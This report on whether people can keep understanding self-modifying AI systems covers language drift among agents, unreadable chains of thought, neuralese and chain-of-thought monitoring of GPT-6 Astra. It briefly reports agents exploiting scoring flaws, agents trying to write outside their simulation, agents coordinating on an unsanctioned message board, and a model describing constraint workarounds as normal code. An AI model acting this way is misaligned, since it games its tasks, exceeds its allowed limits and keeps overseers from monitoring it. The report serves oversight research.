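# Shared understanding between humans and self-modifying AI systems

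## What does shared understanding require, and how can it break down?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers, whether an AI system or an emulated brain (a working simulation of a particular biological brain). Calling it a mind does not imply that it is conscious. Almost all the evidence so far concerns large language models and the agents that developers build by connecting these models to software that lets them edit files, run programs and work on a task over many steps.

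People communicate with these systems mostly in ordinary language. A programmer, for example, asks in English for a code change, and the system describes its work in English. The two sides share an understanding when each can tell what the other's messages refer to and can use them to predict and act correctly. Between people, this depends on things that change slowly, such as a common language. AI systems change much faster. They already rewrite their own notes and code, and in some experiments their own trained parameters, and they do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Whether people can keep understanding them is an open question, and the answer depends largely on what counts as understanding and what changes.

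### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which roughly store what the network has learned. The network also computes activations, temporary lists of numbers that differ from one input to the next and roughly represent the input it is processing.

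Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. They then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Many models write intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If the score depends only on the final answer, it puts no direct pressure on the wording of the chain of thought.

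An ontology, a term from philosophy, is the set of things and properties a mind uses to model the world. A physician who explains illness by the balance of four humours and one who explains it by microbes can agree that a patient has a fever, but they will disagree about what to do next because their ontologies differ.

### Three levels of understanding

Suppose a coding agent reports, "Cleaned up the flaky tests." (A flaky test is an automated check that sometimes fails for no good reason.) Anyone who reads English and knows the jargon can decode the message. To know what it refers to, the programmer must also know which tests the agent meant and whether it repaired or deleted them. Even then, the programmer may not be able to predict what the agent will do with the next failing test, which might fail because the program really is broken.

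In practice, someone can reach one of these levels without reaching another. A reader can decode every word and still be wrong about what the words refer to, and this mistake is hard to notice because nothing on the page looks odd. A person can also predict correctly with very little understanding. A spectator who cannot follow any of a chess program's moves can still predict that it will win, which is enough for placing a bet but doesn't help in finding a flaw in its play. The definition of shared understanding above therefore requires both reference and prediction, and requires them of both the person and the system, since a system that misreads its instructions is as much of a problem as a person who misreads its reports.

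### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard model of how signals come to refer to things. In his signalling game, a speaker sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a listener who sees only the signal chooses an act. Both win if the act fits the state. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), Lewis's point was that a signal's meaning is only the convention the pair settles into.

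A simple signalling game has two states and two signals. Soldiers arrive by land or by sea, and a lookout hangs one lantern or two. The lookout has four possible rules (two that tell the states apart and two that show the same lanterns regardless), and the listener has four ways to respond, which makes sixteen pairings. If land and sea are equally likely, twelve of the pairings succeed half the time. Two always fail because the lookout and listener attach opposite meanings to the lanterns. The other two always succeed, with one lantern for land and two for sea or the reverse, and nothing in the game favours one over the other.

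The number of perfect conventions grows quickly with the number of states. Given n states and n signals, the speaker can assign any of n signals to the first state, any of the remaining n − 1 to the second, and so on, which gives n factorial conventions. That is 6 conventions for three states and 3,628,800 for ten.

Suppose an outsider has learned the lantern code by watching, and both partners then switch to the reverse code. The partners still win every round, but the outsider is now wrong every time, which is worse than tossing a coin. With ten states and a new convention picked at random, the outsider would be right about one time in ten, no better than guessing. A smaller change may be more troublesome. If the partners swap just two of their ten signals, the outsider still reads eight messages in ten correctly and has little reason to suspect a change.

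Denamganaï proves the general version. Write s for the speaker's rule, which turns states into messages, and r for the listener's rule, which turns messages back into states. Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of the messages. If the speaker relabels everything and the listener undoes the relabelling, the two changes cancel:

(r ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ s) = r ∘ s

Any score based only on inputs and outputs is therefore exactly the same before and after the relabelling. The outsider's interpretation doesn't include σ⁻¹, so it doesn't undo the relabelling. By a companion result, the outsider does as well on the relabelled messages as they would have done on the originals with their own interpretation scrambled in the same way. Success between the partners, however high, cannot show that a third party reads their messages correctly.

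The proof shows that such relabellings exist, but not that training leads to them. Denamganaï allows that, among the systems training actually produces, partners that communicate well may also be easier for outsiders to read. Models that start from human writing start from a human convention, which should make such relabellings somewhat less likely. However, Denamganaï tested two pairs of networks that pass English text to each other and found signs that one pair had settled on a private convention, a usage that an outsider would not guess. Partners are common in AI systems, since two agents working on one project are partners, and so is an agent that reads a note it wrote earlier.

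### What a system can change about itself

Self-modification means any change a system makes to its own memory, instructions, code, weights or successor. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea through EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that rewrote its own rules of thumb. EURISKO depended heavily on its user's understanding, because the user interpreted the output and weeded out the bad rules by hand. The Gödel machine, a later theoretical design, would rewrite its code only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Current systems mostly test a change instead, and keep it if it scores better.

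Memory and instructions are the easiest parts of an AI system to alter. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems including Memory-R1 and AgeMem, which train a model to decide what to store in its memory, what to update and what to look up again. A person can usually open and read such a memory, but may understand the notes differently from the agent.

An AI system can also change its own code and tools. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a program that begins with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, the program picks an agent from the archive. That agent analyses the logs of its past attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The program then tests the result on a coding benchmark. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems,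 had risen from 20% to 50%. The underlying model's weights stayed the same, but the software around it gained features such as better editing tools and a way to review solutions.

A newer system, AIDE², applies the same idea to an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run in which the system worked on its own and proposed 99 rewrites of the agent. Seven passed the test for acceptance, and the agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A comparable agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The engineers' agent also wrote the rewrites. The rate at which agents exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task fell from 55% to 32%, although the selection had not aimed at this. The change was welcome, but a person relying on experience with the first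 version would have overestimated how often the last one exploited the scoring.

Changes to a model's weights are more fundamental and harder to interpret. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model receives new information and writes a "self-edit" consisting of training examples and, where useful, training settings. Fine-tuning on the self-edit then permanently alters the model's weights. The model learns to write better self-edits through reinforcement learning, with the updated model's performance as the reward. An engineer can read the self-edit but can't easily interpret the resulting changes to the weights.

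The remaining case is successors, models that earlier models design and train. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) uses a scale from the AI developer Anthropic that runs from humans writing all the code, through coding assistants and agents that delegate to other agents, to agents that design and train the next model. As of late 2026, practice has not reached that last step. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's agents speed up its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the harder coding tasks related to running finished models. OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work.

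Even people with unusual access have trouble saying how much AI is speeding up AI development. The independent evaluator METR examined the overall pace of progress at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found models improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the figure fell to 1.4 when models from other companies were included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure.

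There is some dispute about when a system counts as modifying itself. If engineers retrain a model, the model has not modified itself, but a system defined to include the model, the training software and whatever triggers the training may have. Koch (2026) argues in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* that every claim of self-modification must state the system's boundary. Koch also sorts modifications by what the system changes: a local rule (such as a weight), the mechanism that makes changes, or the criterion by which it judges them. Koch finds no uncontroversial case of a current AI system that revises its own criterion. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² are consistent with this finding, since people fixed the tests in both. A fixed criterion is reassuring because someone who cannot follow the rewrites can still know what they are selected for. What would follow if the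 system could change the criterion too is so far mostly a theoretical question.

Koch also observes that a system can change itself "blindly", with no internal representation of the change, so asking it what is different may produce nothing useful. Engineers can often inspect the code and weights from outside, but that does not show that the system could describe itself correctly.

Optimists can point out that most present self-modification happens in text that people can read. Ren and colleagues note that earlier self-improving programs had to search through low-level code or raw weights, whereas current ones reason about their changes, and largely make them, in natural language and ordinary programming languages. Pessimists can reply that being readable is only the first of the three levels.

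### Four breakdowns

Understanding can fail in at least four ways, and each corresponds to a different part of Lewis's game.

Words can change meaning, as in the lantern switch, though usually more slowly. Language drift occurs when a system's use of words gradually departs from ordinary human use. Old words can take on new senses, and agents can coin words among themselves. The failure is easy to miss because decoding still seems to work. The remedy, at least in principle, is for someone to find out the new convention.

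AI systems can reason and communicate without using language. A network can do more of its reasoning in activations, the numbers it computes internally, before it produces a word, for example by passing them repeatedly through the same layers. Two networks could also exchange activations directly. Researchers call such reasoning or messages neuralese. An outside observer sees few or none of these signals, which reduces monitorability, meaning how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and why.

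Understanding can break down when one side lacks distinctions that the other makes, and translation alone cannot repair this difference in ontology. In the lantern story, everyone agrees that there are two states, land and sea. Suppose instead that the speaker distinguishes ten states and the outsider has only five categories, each covering two of them. Even with a perfect dictionary, the outsider can only narrow each message to two possible states. If those states call for different actions, the outsider has to guess between them until someone teaches the missing distinction.

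Finally, shared understanding can break down when messages are too many or too fast for a person to follow, even if each one is clear. AIDE² proposed a rewrite about every two hours, day and night, for eight days. One engineer could probably have kept up with that, but it was only one experiment. According to Udinmwen's article, the heaviest use of coding agents costs $23,000 a day for a single researcher, which buys more output than anyone reads.

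The four can also reinforce one another. In the example of the partners who swapped two signals out of ten, each message the outsider checks against the facts has a one-in-five chance of exposing the swap. If the outsider has time to check only one message in a hundred, the first error will come to light after about 500 messages on average. A partner that modifies itself often enough may have changed the code again by then.

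## How do AI agents come to use words in their own way?

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers at Facebook trained pairs of agents to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. (This is Mike Lewis, not the philosopher David Lewis.) Both agents saw the same items, but each had its own point values and could not see the other's. They exchanged messages until one declared a deal, and then each gave its own report of the agreed split. If the two reports differed, both agents scored zero.

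The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. This made them fluent but too willing to compromise, so the researchers added reinforcement learning, in which the agents practised against each other. The training credited each word according to how many points the agent won at the end, compared with its running average. A strange phrase therefore earned the same reward as normal English if it led to the same deal, and when both agents were learning, each could adjust to the other's strange phrases. Lewis and colleagues found that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language", which is known as language drift.

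The researchers solved this by letting only one agent learn and pairing it with a frozen model that imitated people. The learning agent could only win points with language that the frozen model handled well, so it had little to gain from giving words new meanings. After every four rounds of reinforcement learning, the researchers also gave the agent a round of practice at imitating people.

The trained agents could still converse with people, although the fix was not perfect. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text that people wrote, so a lower score means the model is closer to human usage. The agent trained only to imitate people scored 5.47, and the agent also trained with reinforcement learning scored 5.86. Lewis and colleagues point out that the gap could reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

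Success with the frozen partner also carried over poorly to people. The trained agent beat the frozen model by 7.1 points to 4.2 on average, but scored only 4.3 against people, slightly less than the pure imitator's 4.7. About a third of its negotiations with people ended without a deal, probably more because of stubbornness than vocabulary. Still, an agent can get better at dealing with a frozen imitation of a person without getting better at dealing with people.

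Some of the press coverage went well beyond these results, such as the World Economic Forum's headline *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017). Lewis and colleagues mention the drift mainly to explain why they kept one partner fixed, and they also report a solution that worked. They did not test whether the drifted messages amounted to a language, for example by checking whether the same odd phrase reliably meant the same thing.

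Later methods try to limit drift without a permanently frozen partner. Seeded iterated learning, introduced in 2020, copies a model trained on human language (the seed). The copy practises the task until it improves, and may start to drift. It then produces a limited set of example messages. The original learns by imitating these, and then the next round begins. This is meant to pass on the useful skill without many of the odd habits, which are harder to pick up from a few examples.

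However, passing a language on to new learners can damage it. In the experiments in *Searching for Structure* (2024), language models learned small artificial languages, used them in a communication game and passed them on. The languages became easier to learn over the generations, but they could also degrade. A language with one word for everything, for example, would be very easy to learn but useless for communication.

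### Drift without training

All of these remedies work by controlling how a model's weights change. An agent's use of words can still drift after its model's weights are fixed, because the agent can store new expressions in its notes or pick them up from the current conversation.

Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents acted out a medical emergency over repeated rounds. A cube-shaped alien, called a Veyru, falls ill on Earth. A stranger at the scene can see the symptoms but knows nothing about Veyru medicine, while a doctor on the phone knows the medicine but can't see the patient. The patient gets worse the longer they talk.

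In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents developed their own languages, with parts they could recombine and rules for building new word forms. People could not understand the languages. The researchers found that this change depended on pressure to be efficient, strong underlying models, and a "postmortem" stage in which the agents could agree on conventions.

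In a made-up example, an agent asks a colleague for "an independent check by someone who has not seen the argument". Next time it asks for "a cold check", and the colleague understands because it remembers the earlier request. The new phrase saves time by using three words instead of eleven, and neither agent has a reason to explain it, so they keep it and eventually stop using the long version. Someone who starts reading the log at this point sees only the short form.

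Some researchers encourage this process. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, several agents invent compact symbol systems for reasoning. The method keeps the systems that produce correct answers with fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), whether or not a person can read the symbols.

Expressions can also spread without saving effort. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) looks at 1,201 usernames that agents chose on a wiki. The wiki required a username, but nothing told the agents what to pick. They built names such as OpenAIResearchHelperMay08 from capitalised pieces, using only 256 different pieces in all. If a fifth of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers put "Scout" in theirs. The thirty names before those had much less influence.

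This pattern can be reproduced by a simple model in which each piece of a new name is copied from one of the last thirty names with probability 1 − ε and is new with probability ε. The same model describes how human first names go in and out of fashion. A word's popularity among agents is therefore weak evidence that it means anything important to them.

### Eight simulated towns

The best-known case of 2026 comes from the New York company Emergence, which runs agents in simulated towns for weeks at a time. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents move between places such as a library and a town hall, and keep a record of events, a diary and notes on their relationships. They can also write new software tools and vote on whether the town should adopt them.

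For the second run, Emergence put ten agents in each of eight towns for 16 days. Seven towns each used a single company's model, and the eighth used a mixture. Fernández de Lis (2026) reports in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* that the share of messages the researchers could not understand rose steeply within days. It approached 55% in the Gemini town and 50% in the GPT town, exceeded 40% in the Claude town, and reached 20% in the DeepSeek town. In the Qwen and Mistral towns, it stayed below 5% for almost the whole run. The Grok town collapsed on the fourth day.

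The researchers did work out some of the agents' expressions:

| Expression | Town | Local meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean null | GPT | a verified absence of a signal, which itself counts as evidence | 863 |
| name-first | Claude | taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | 1,065 |
| cold read | mixed models | an independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |

Others, such as "mouthless action-change", defeated them.

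The gap between 55% and 5% suggests that drift depends heavily on the model, although Emergence ran each town only once and the ranking might change in another run. The percentages also leave out any message that the researchers thought they understood but didn't. For example, "cold read" already has a meaning in English, a performance from a script the actor hasn't seen before, so a reader could easily assume the agents meant that.

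### How names take hold

Most new names don't spread. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), by the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues, tracked coined names through 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. The towns are probably Emergence's, since the phrase "clean null" appears in both accounts, so the two studies should not count as fully independent evidence.

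In every setting, agents coined many names, but few became shared. Agents were more likely to adopt a name they had been exposed to, and adoption was highest among those close to whoever coined it. Shorter names did better in the towns and on the social network. The names that spread across a whole town within hours were mostly for tools and proposals, which the agents needed to mention. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) adds that the agents built 50 tools that any resident could call by name once the town voted to register them. Twenty-nine of these tools were used by at least eight of a town's ten agents.

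It is hard to tell from these observations whether agents are using words with new meanings or just talking about a new topic, so the researchers also ran guessing games. They gave populations of ten agents six objects with no distinguishing features. Agents running on Qwen used words like "red" and "green" for the objects, although they had no information about colour. As in the signalling game, any shared assignment of words to objects would have worked.

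The researchers then ran 20 new populations and looked at the last 20 rounds. Two agents used the same word for an object 63% of the time if they came from the same population, and 16% of the time if they came from different ones. The 16% is a generous figure because the objects had no features, which left no obvious way to match them across populations, and the researchers chose the matching that gave the highest agreement.

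This is probably the clearest evidence that ordinary words can acquire local meanings among agents. An outsider would recognise the word "red" but couldn't tell which object it referred to. Agreement was only partial, and even members of the same population used different words more than a third of the time. Qwen's town in the Emergence experiment was one of the easiest to read. The Qwen versions may differ, but a low share of unreadable messages doesn't guarantee that the readable ones mean what they seem to mean.

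Groups can also settle on words that their members would not have favoured individually. *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's, describes a 2025 experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which agents interacted without a leader and arrived at shared naming conventions. A group's bias could come from the interactions rather than from the individual agents. Small groups of committed agents could also lead the others to adopt a new name. The results held for four language models. Testing a single agent may therefore not reveal which word a group will choose, and an outsider who has learned the word can't count on the group keeping it.

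### Communities that already talk alike

Moltbook, the social network in Baronchelli's study, is a forum site much like Reddit whose users are AI agents. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, analysed 3.1 million posts and 1.7 million comments from about 179,000 agents, and looked closely at 42 of the site's communities.

The communities' vocabularies became less alike. Li and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two communities use every word equally often and grows as their word frequencies differ. The average over all pairs of communities rose from 0.39 to 0.52. Of 861 pairs, 816 showed an upward trend, and 443 of the trends were statistically significant. Convergence within communities was less consistent. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of the 42 communities and significantly less alike in eight. Smaller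 and more specialised communities converged faster.

Li and colleagues found that agents' first posts in a community already resembled that community's posts more than those of a randomly chosen one. Agents whose posts fitted in stayed active for longer. The agents who stayed longest did not come to sound more alike, whereas people who join a forum often pick up the local way of talking. Posts close to a community's usual style and subject also tended to get more votes, which may have helped to keep that style and subject from changing.

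There are two reasons not to apply this result to all agents. First, the Moltbook agents do not appear to have had long-term memory. Each post came from a fixed description of the agent's personality and whatever was in the thread, so an agent had little way to carry a new habit from one thread to the next. Emergence's agents could carry habits over because they kept diaries. Second, the measurements capture what agents talk about as well as how they use words. A community about digital currencies will develop a distinctive vocabulary even if every word keeps its usual meaning.

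A word can last on a site even if the agents there forget it, as long as it stays on the page for others to copy. According to Baronchelli, about half of the widely adopted names from Moltbook's first two weeks turned up again in April or later, more than two months after the launch.

### Secret code or jargon?

According to the headline of Fernández de Lis's article, agents invented their language "to shut humans out". Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) appeared the next day. If agents were deliberately hiding what they said, overseers would have to treat them as adversaries, but if they were only abbreviating, an overseer could learn their terms roughly as a new employee learns office jargon.

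Some of the Emergence agents' messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical terms with no clear referent. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, argues that nobody has shown that the agents tried to conceal anything or invented an entirely new language. The terms with no clear referent may mean as little to the agents as they do to the researchers, in which case there is no hidden meaning to recover.

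People behave in much the same way. In a 2015 experiment by Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli, participants met in pairs and earned a reward if they gave the same name to a face. They could see their partner's choice but not what the rest of the group was doing. When anyone could meet anyone, one name eventually took over. Different local names could survive when the network restricted who met whom, even though nobody was trying to keep outsiders from understanding.

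The evidence on learning also fits jargon better than a secret code. In the Veyru experiments, new agents learned an existing language just from seeing it in use. Weaker models could also learn such a language, though they could not have developed one. A code that depended on a hidden key would presumably be harder to pick up. People found the same languages incomprehensible, which is compatible with jargon because someone who reads a finished message has missed the history that gave it meaning.

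Yet people may still be unable to learn these languages in practice. A reader can study 1,472 uses of "cold read", but a name that only two agents ever used may appear just a handful of times. The researchers failed to decipher some expressions even though the platform logs every message and action. An overseer of real agents will often have less information and less time to study it.

One finding in Baronchelli's study should also worry people who accept the jargon reading. After agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, they coined a burst of new names. They weren't necessarily hiding the attempt, because any new project needs new names. But the finding suggests that unfamiliar vocabulary may be most common when an overseer most needs to follow the conversation.

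A more direct test would vary whether agents believe people are reading their messages. Agents that want to hide should become harder to understand when they expect people to read them, whereas agents that are only saving time should write in much the same way, or perhaps more clearly. Emergence's experiment can't settle this because it ran each town once under the same rules.

Even if these words are jargon, a list of definitions may not be enough to understand them. In one town, an agent turned the phrase "clean null" into a result code, CLEAN_NULL, in a grading tool. Baronchelli points out that a reader would then need to know what the tool counted as a proper test, which is a fact about the software rather than the phrase.

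METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. One agent first used the word RESETWATCH in a message about a reset, and a second agent then made it the name of a system that recorded each reset of their environment. Some agents posted HOLD or VETO when they wanted others to delay or drop something that affected their shared infrastructure. An English speaker can guess roughly what HOLD means, but has to look at what the other agents did next to find out whether they treated it as an order or a suggestion.

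## Why might AI reasoning stop being readable?

Agents' messages to each other can be hard to follow, but most models still write their chains of thought in language a person can read. An overseer can check this text for mistakes or bad intentions, sometimes before the model acts. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Loss of Oversight*, they judged the chain of thought to be the most informative signal that monitors currently have, but also to be under significant pressure.

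### Why models write their reasoning down

A language model produces text one token at a time. To choose a token, it passes activations through a fixed series of layers, and each layer can build only on what the layers before it have computed. The number of layers, called the model's depth, therefore limits how many steps that each depend on the last it can complete before it has to write a token. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) reports that leading models have around 100 layers, as GPT-3 did six years earlier, although developers have made almost everything else about them much bigger.

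Suppose a problem takes 300 steps, each needing the result of the one before, and a network with 100 layers can do one step per layer. A single pass completes the first 100 steps. If the network writes down its result so far, the next pass can read it at the first layer and continue from step 101, so three passes finish the problem. Real networks don't divide their work so neatly, but the principle is the same. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares writing down these intermediate results to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem.

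In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, each pass can use the activations of earlier passes as well as the written tokens. However, each layer can use only what lower layers computed in those earlier passes. A result computed at the top of the network can reach the bottom only through a written token, so long calculations have to go through text.

### How much fits in a word

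Text is a narrow channel. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits.

The activations for one token might consist of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each, which gives

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits.

A model would have to write about 3,950 tokens to match the raw capacity of a single list of activations.

Both figures are upper limits. Ordinary language is predictable, so a typical token carries well under 16 bits, and many of the bits in the activations are probably noise or repetition. But even if only 1% of those bits were useful, one list of activations would hold as much information as 39 tokens carrying the full 16 bits each. A model that could pass its activations forward directly might therefore write much less.

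Developers have still had good reasons to stay with text. Models learn to use it from human writing, with no extra effort from developers. Text also makes training faster, because all the earlier words are already there and a network can learn from every position in a document at once. If each step needed the activations from the end of the previous step, the computer would have to work through the steps in order. The experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether latent reasoning, which takes place in activations, will eventually replace reasoning in text.

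### When the words turn strange

A chain of thought can become unreadable while still consisting of words. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models have written strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", or used "vantage" where its ordinary sense doesn't fit. The words are familiar, but it's hard to say what they refer to.

Reinforcement learning may be the cause, as it was with Facebook's bargaining agents. When training rewards only the final answer, it also reinforces any useless word that happens to appear in several successful attempts. The word becomes slightly more common, so it appears in more successful attempts and is reinforced again. Alternatively, a word that looks useless may have acquired a use, such as marking a change of approach. Researchers could check by deleting or replacing the word and seeing whether the model's answers get worse. Readers can probably skip the word if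 the answers don't get worse, but otherwise they need to learn what it does.

The evidence so far doesn't suggest that reinforcement learning always makes reasoning harder to read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found no meaningful decline in monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that monitorability sometimes improved early in training on problems with checkable answers, even though no one was aiming for it. This depended strongly on the training data, including how diverse it was.

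Scoring the chain of thought is riskier, because the model then learns to write whatever the grader scores highly. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends against training chains of thought to "look nice". OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. Its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, but the company would expect one if the training pressure were strong enough.

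### Working without text

Even if the words stay ordinary, a model may need fewer of them. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors measured how much models can do with no chain of thought. They used 43 benchmarks and graded the tasks by how long a person typically needs. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it gets right half the time. They found that the horizon without a chain of thought had doubled roughly every year.

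OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, went well beyond that. AISI found that, without written working, it could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The best model AISI had tested before reached about 6 minutes. That increase is 2.7 doublings, or nearly three years of progress at the earlier rate. The comparison is rough, since AISI and Ward's team used different tasks and both had to estimate how long people would take.

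A model without a chain of thought might still do its working elsewhere, such as in the answer itself or in the commands it sends to its tools. OpenAI checked for this and reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, that Astra also improved on tasks that demand an immediate number, which leave no room for working. OpenAI has no plans to let customers switch the reasoning off, but a model that can manage without written reasoning may write less of it anyway.

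### Looping inside the network

Developers can also change the architecture so that more thinking happens between one token and the next. In a looped transformer, a design also known as recurrent depth, the activations go through the same block of layers several times before the network produces a token. If a 60-layer network runs its middle 40 layers three times, its effective depth is 10 + 3 × 40 + 10 = 140, with no additional weights to store. 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* traces the design from the Universal Transformer of 2018 to recent models such as ByteDance's Ouro.

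A looped model still has to write a token after its loops, so looping may only shorten its written reasoning. A more radical design would skip the token and feed the final activations back in as the next input, which is what researchers usually mean by neuralese. The two designs differ less as the number of loops grows. Vegesna and Dahal would like to see networks with ten million layers. Such a network could perform as many sequential steps for one token as a 100-layer network performs over 100,000 tokens.

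Their reason is efficiency. In their experiments, greater depth made training 1.6 times as efficient at a budget of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and they project a factor of 3.1 at 10²⁶. The second figure is a long extrapolation from the first, but if it is roughly right, a company that sticks with shallow, readable models would pay several times as much for the same performance.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

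On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model with recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the project. As Hashim recounts, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project answered with a string of expletives. He had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a leading company adopts neuralese and can no longer read its models' reasoning.

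OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring the chain of thought, and that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". If GPT-4 has about 100 layers, Astra can take at most about 200 steps per token, as many as an ordinary model takes in two passes. It would still have to write out most long calculations. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. According to 机器之心, he also wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

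The reply makes it unlikely that Astra is a neuralese model, but it didn't satisfy everyone. Hashim describes a view that no company should trade any readable reasoning for performance, however little, because it is important to establish a norm against doing so. This view has some merit. Doubling the depth is a modest step, but if competitors each doubled it again, three such steps would multiply the depth by eight without any single step looking alarming. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) calls chain-of-thought monitoring imperfect but still objects to weakening it.

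### What the tests of Astra found

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In each test, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some tests, the task includes a planted hint, and the monitor judges whether it influenced the first model's answer. In others, the monitor identifies the steps the model took to solve a problem, or judges whether the result has some property, such as cheating on a coding task. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

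The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears. If the score is the product of the two, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths. Monitors that saw everything also did worse on Astra, but those that saw only actions and outputs did better. Some of that improvement was real, since in two tests Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hint that had influenced them. In other tests, OpenAI attributed the difference to flaws in the tests or to monitors misreading Sol.

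Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to leave out evidence the monitor needed. When the researchers compared longer chains of similar length, much of the gap closed. The wording also differed in coding tasks that Astra could complete only by getting around a constraint. Astra often described its workaround as a normal way of organising code, while Sol was more likely to describe it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor that relies on models describing their workarounds frankly will miss more of them.

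Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, explains the design in detail but doubts that it is the cause, arguing that a stronger model writes out less reasoning because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. Raschka notes that in the GPT-5.6 family, the Luna model uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret. This argument accounts well for shorter chains of reasoning, but not for the tests in which Astra remained harder to monitor at equal length.

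Astra also seems to behave better than Sol. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) likens the two trends, towards better behaviour and less readable reasoning, to a seesaw. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. If monitors find Astra harder to read, missed misbehaviour could account for some of this drop. It could account for all of it only if the monitor's detection rate for Astra was less than half its rate for Sol. That seems unlikely, because serious cases such as deleting someone's data tend to show up in a model's actions, and Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's.

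### Better predictors write less

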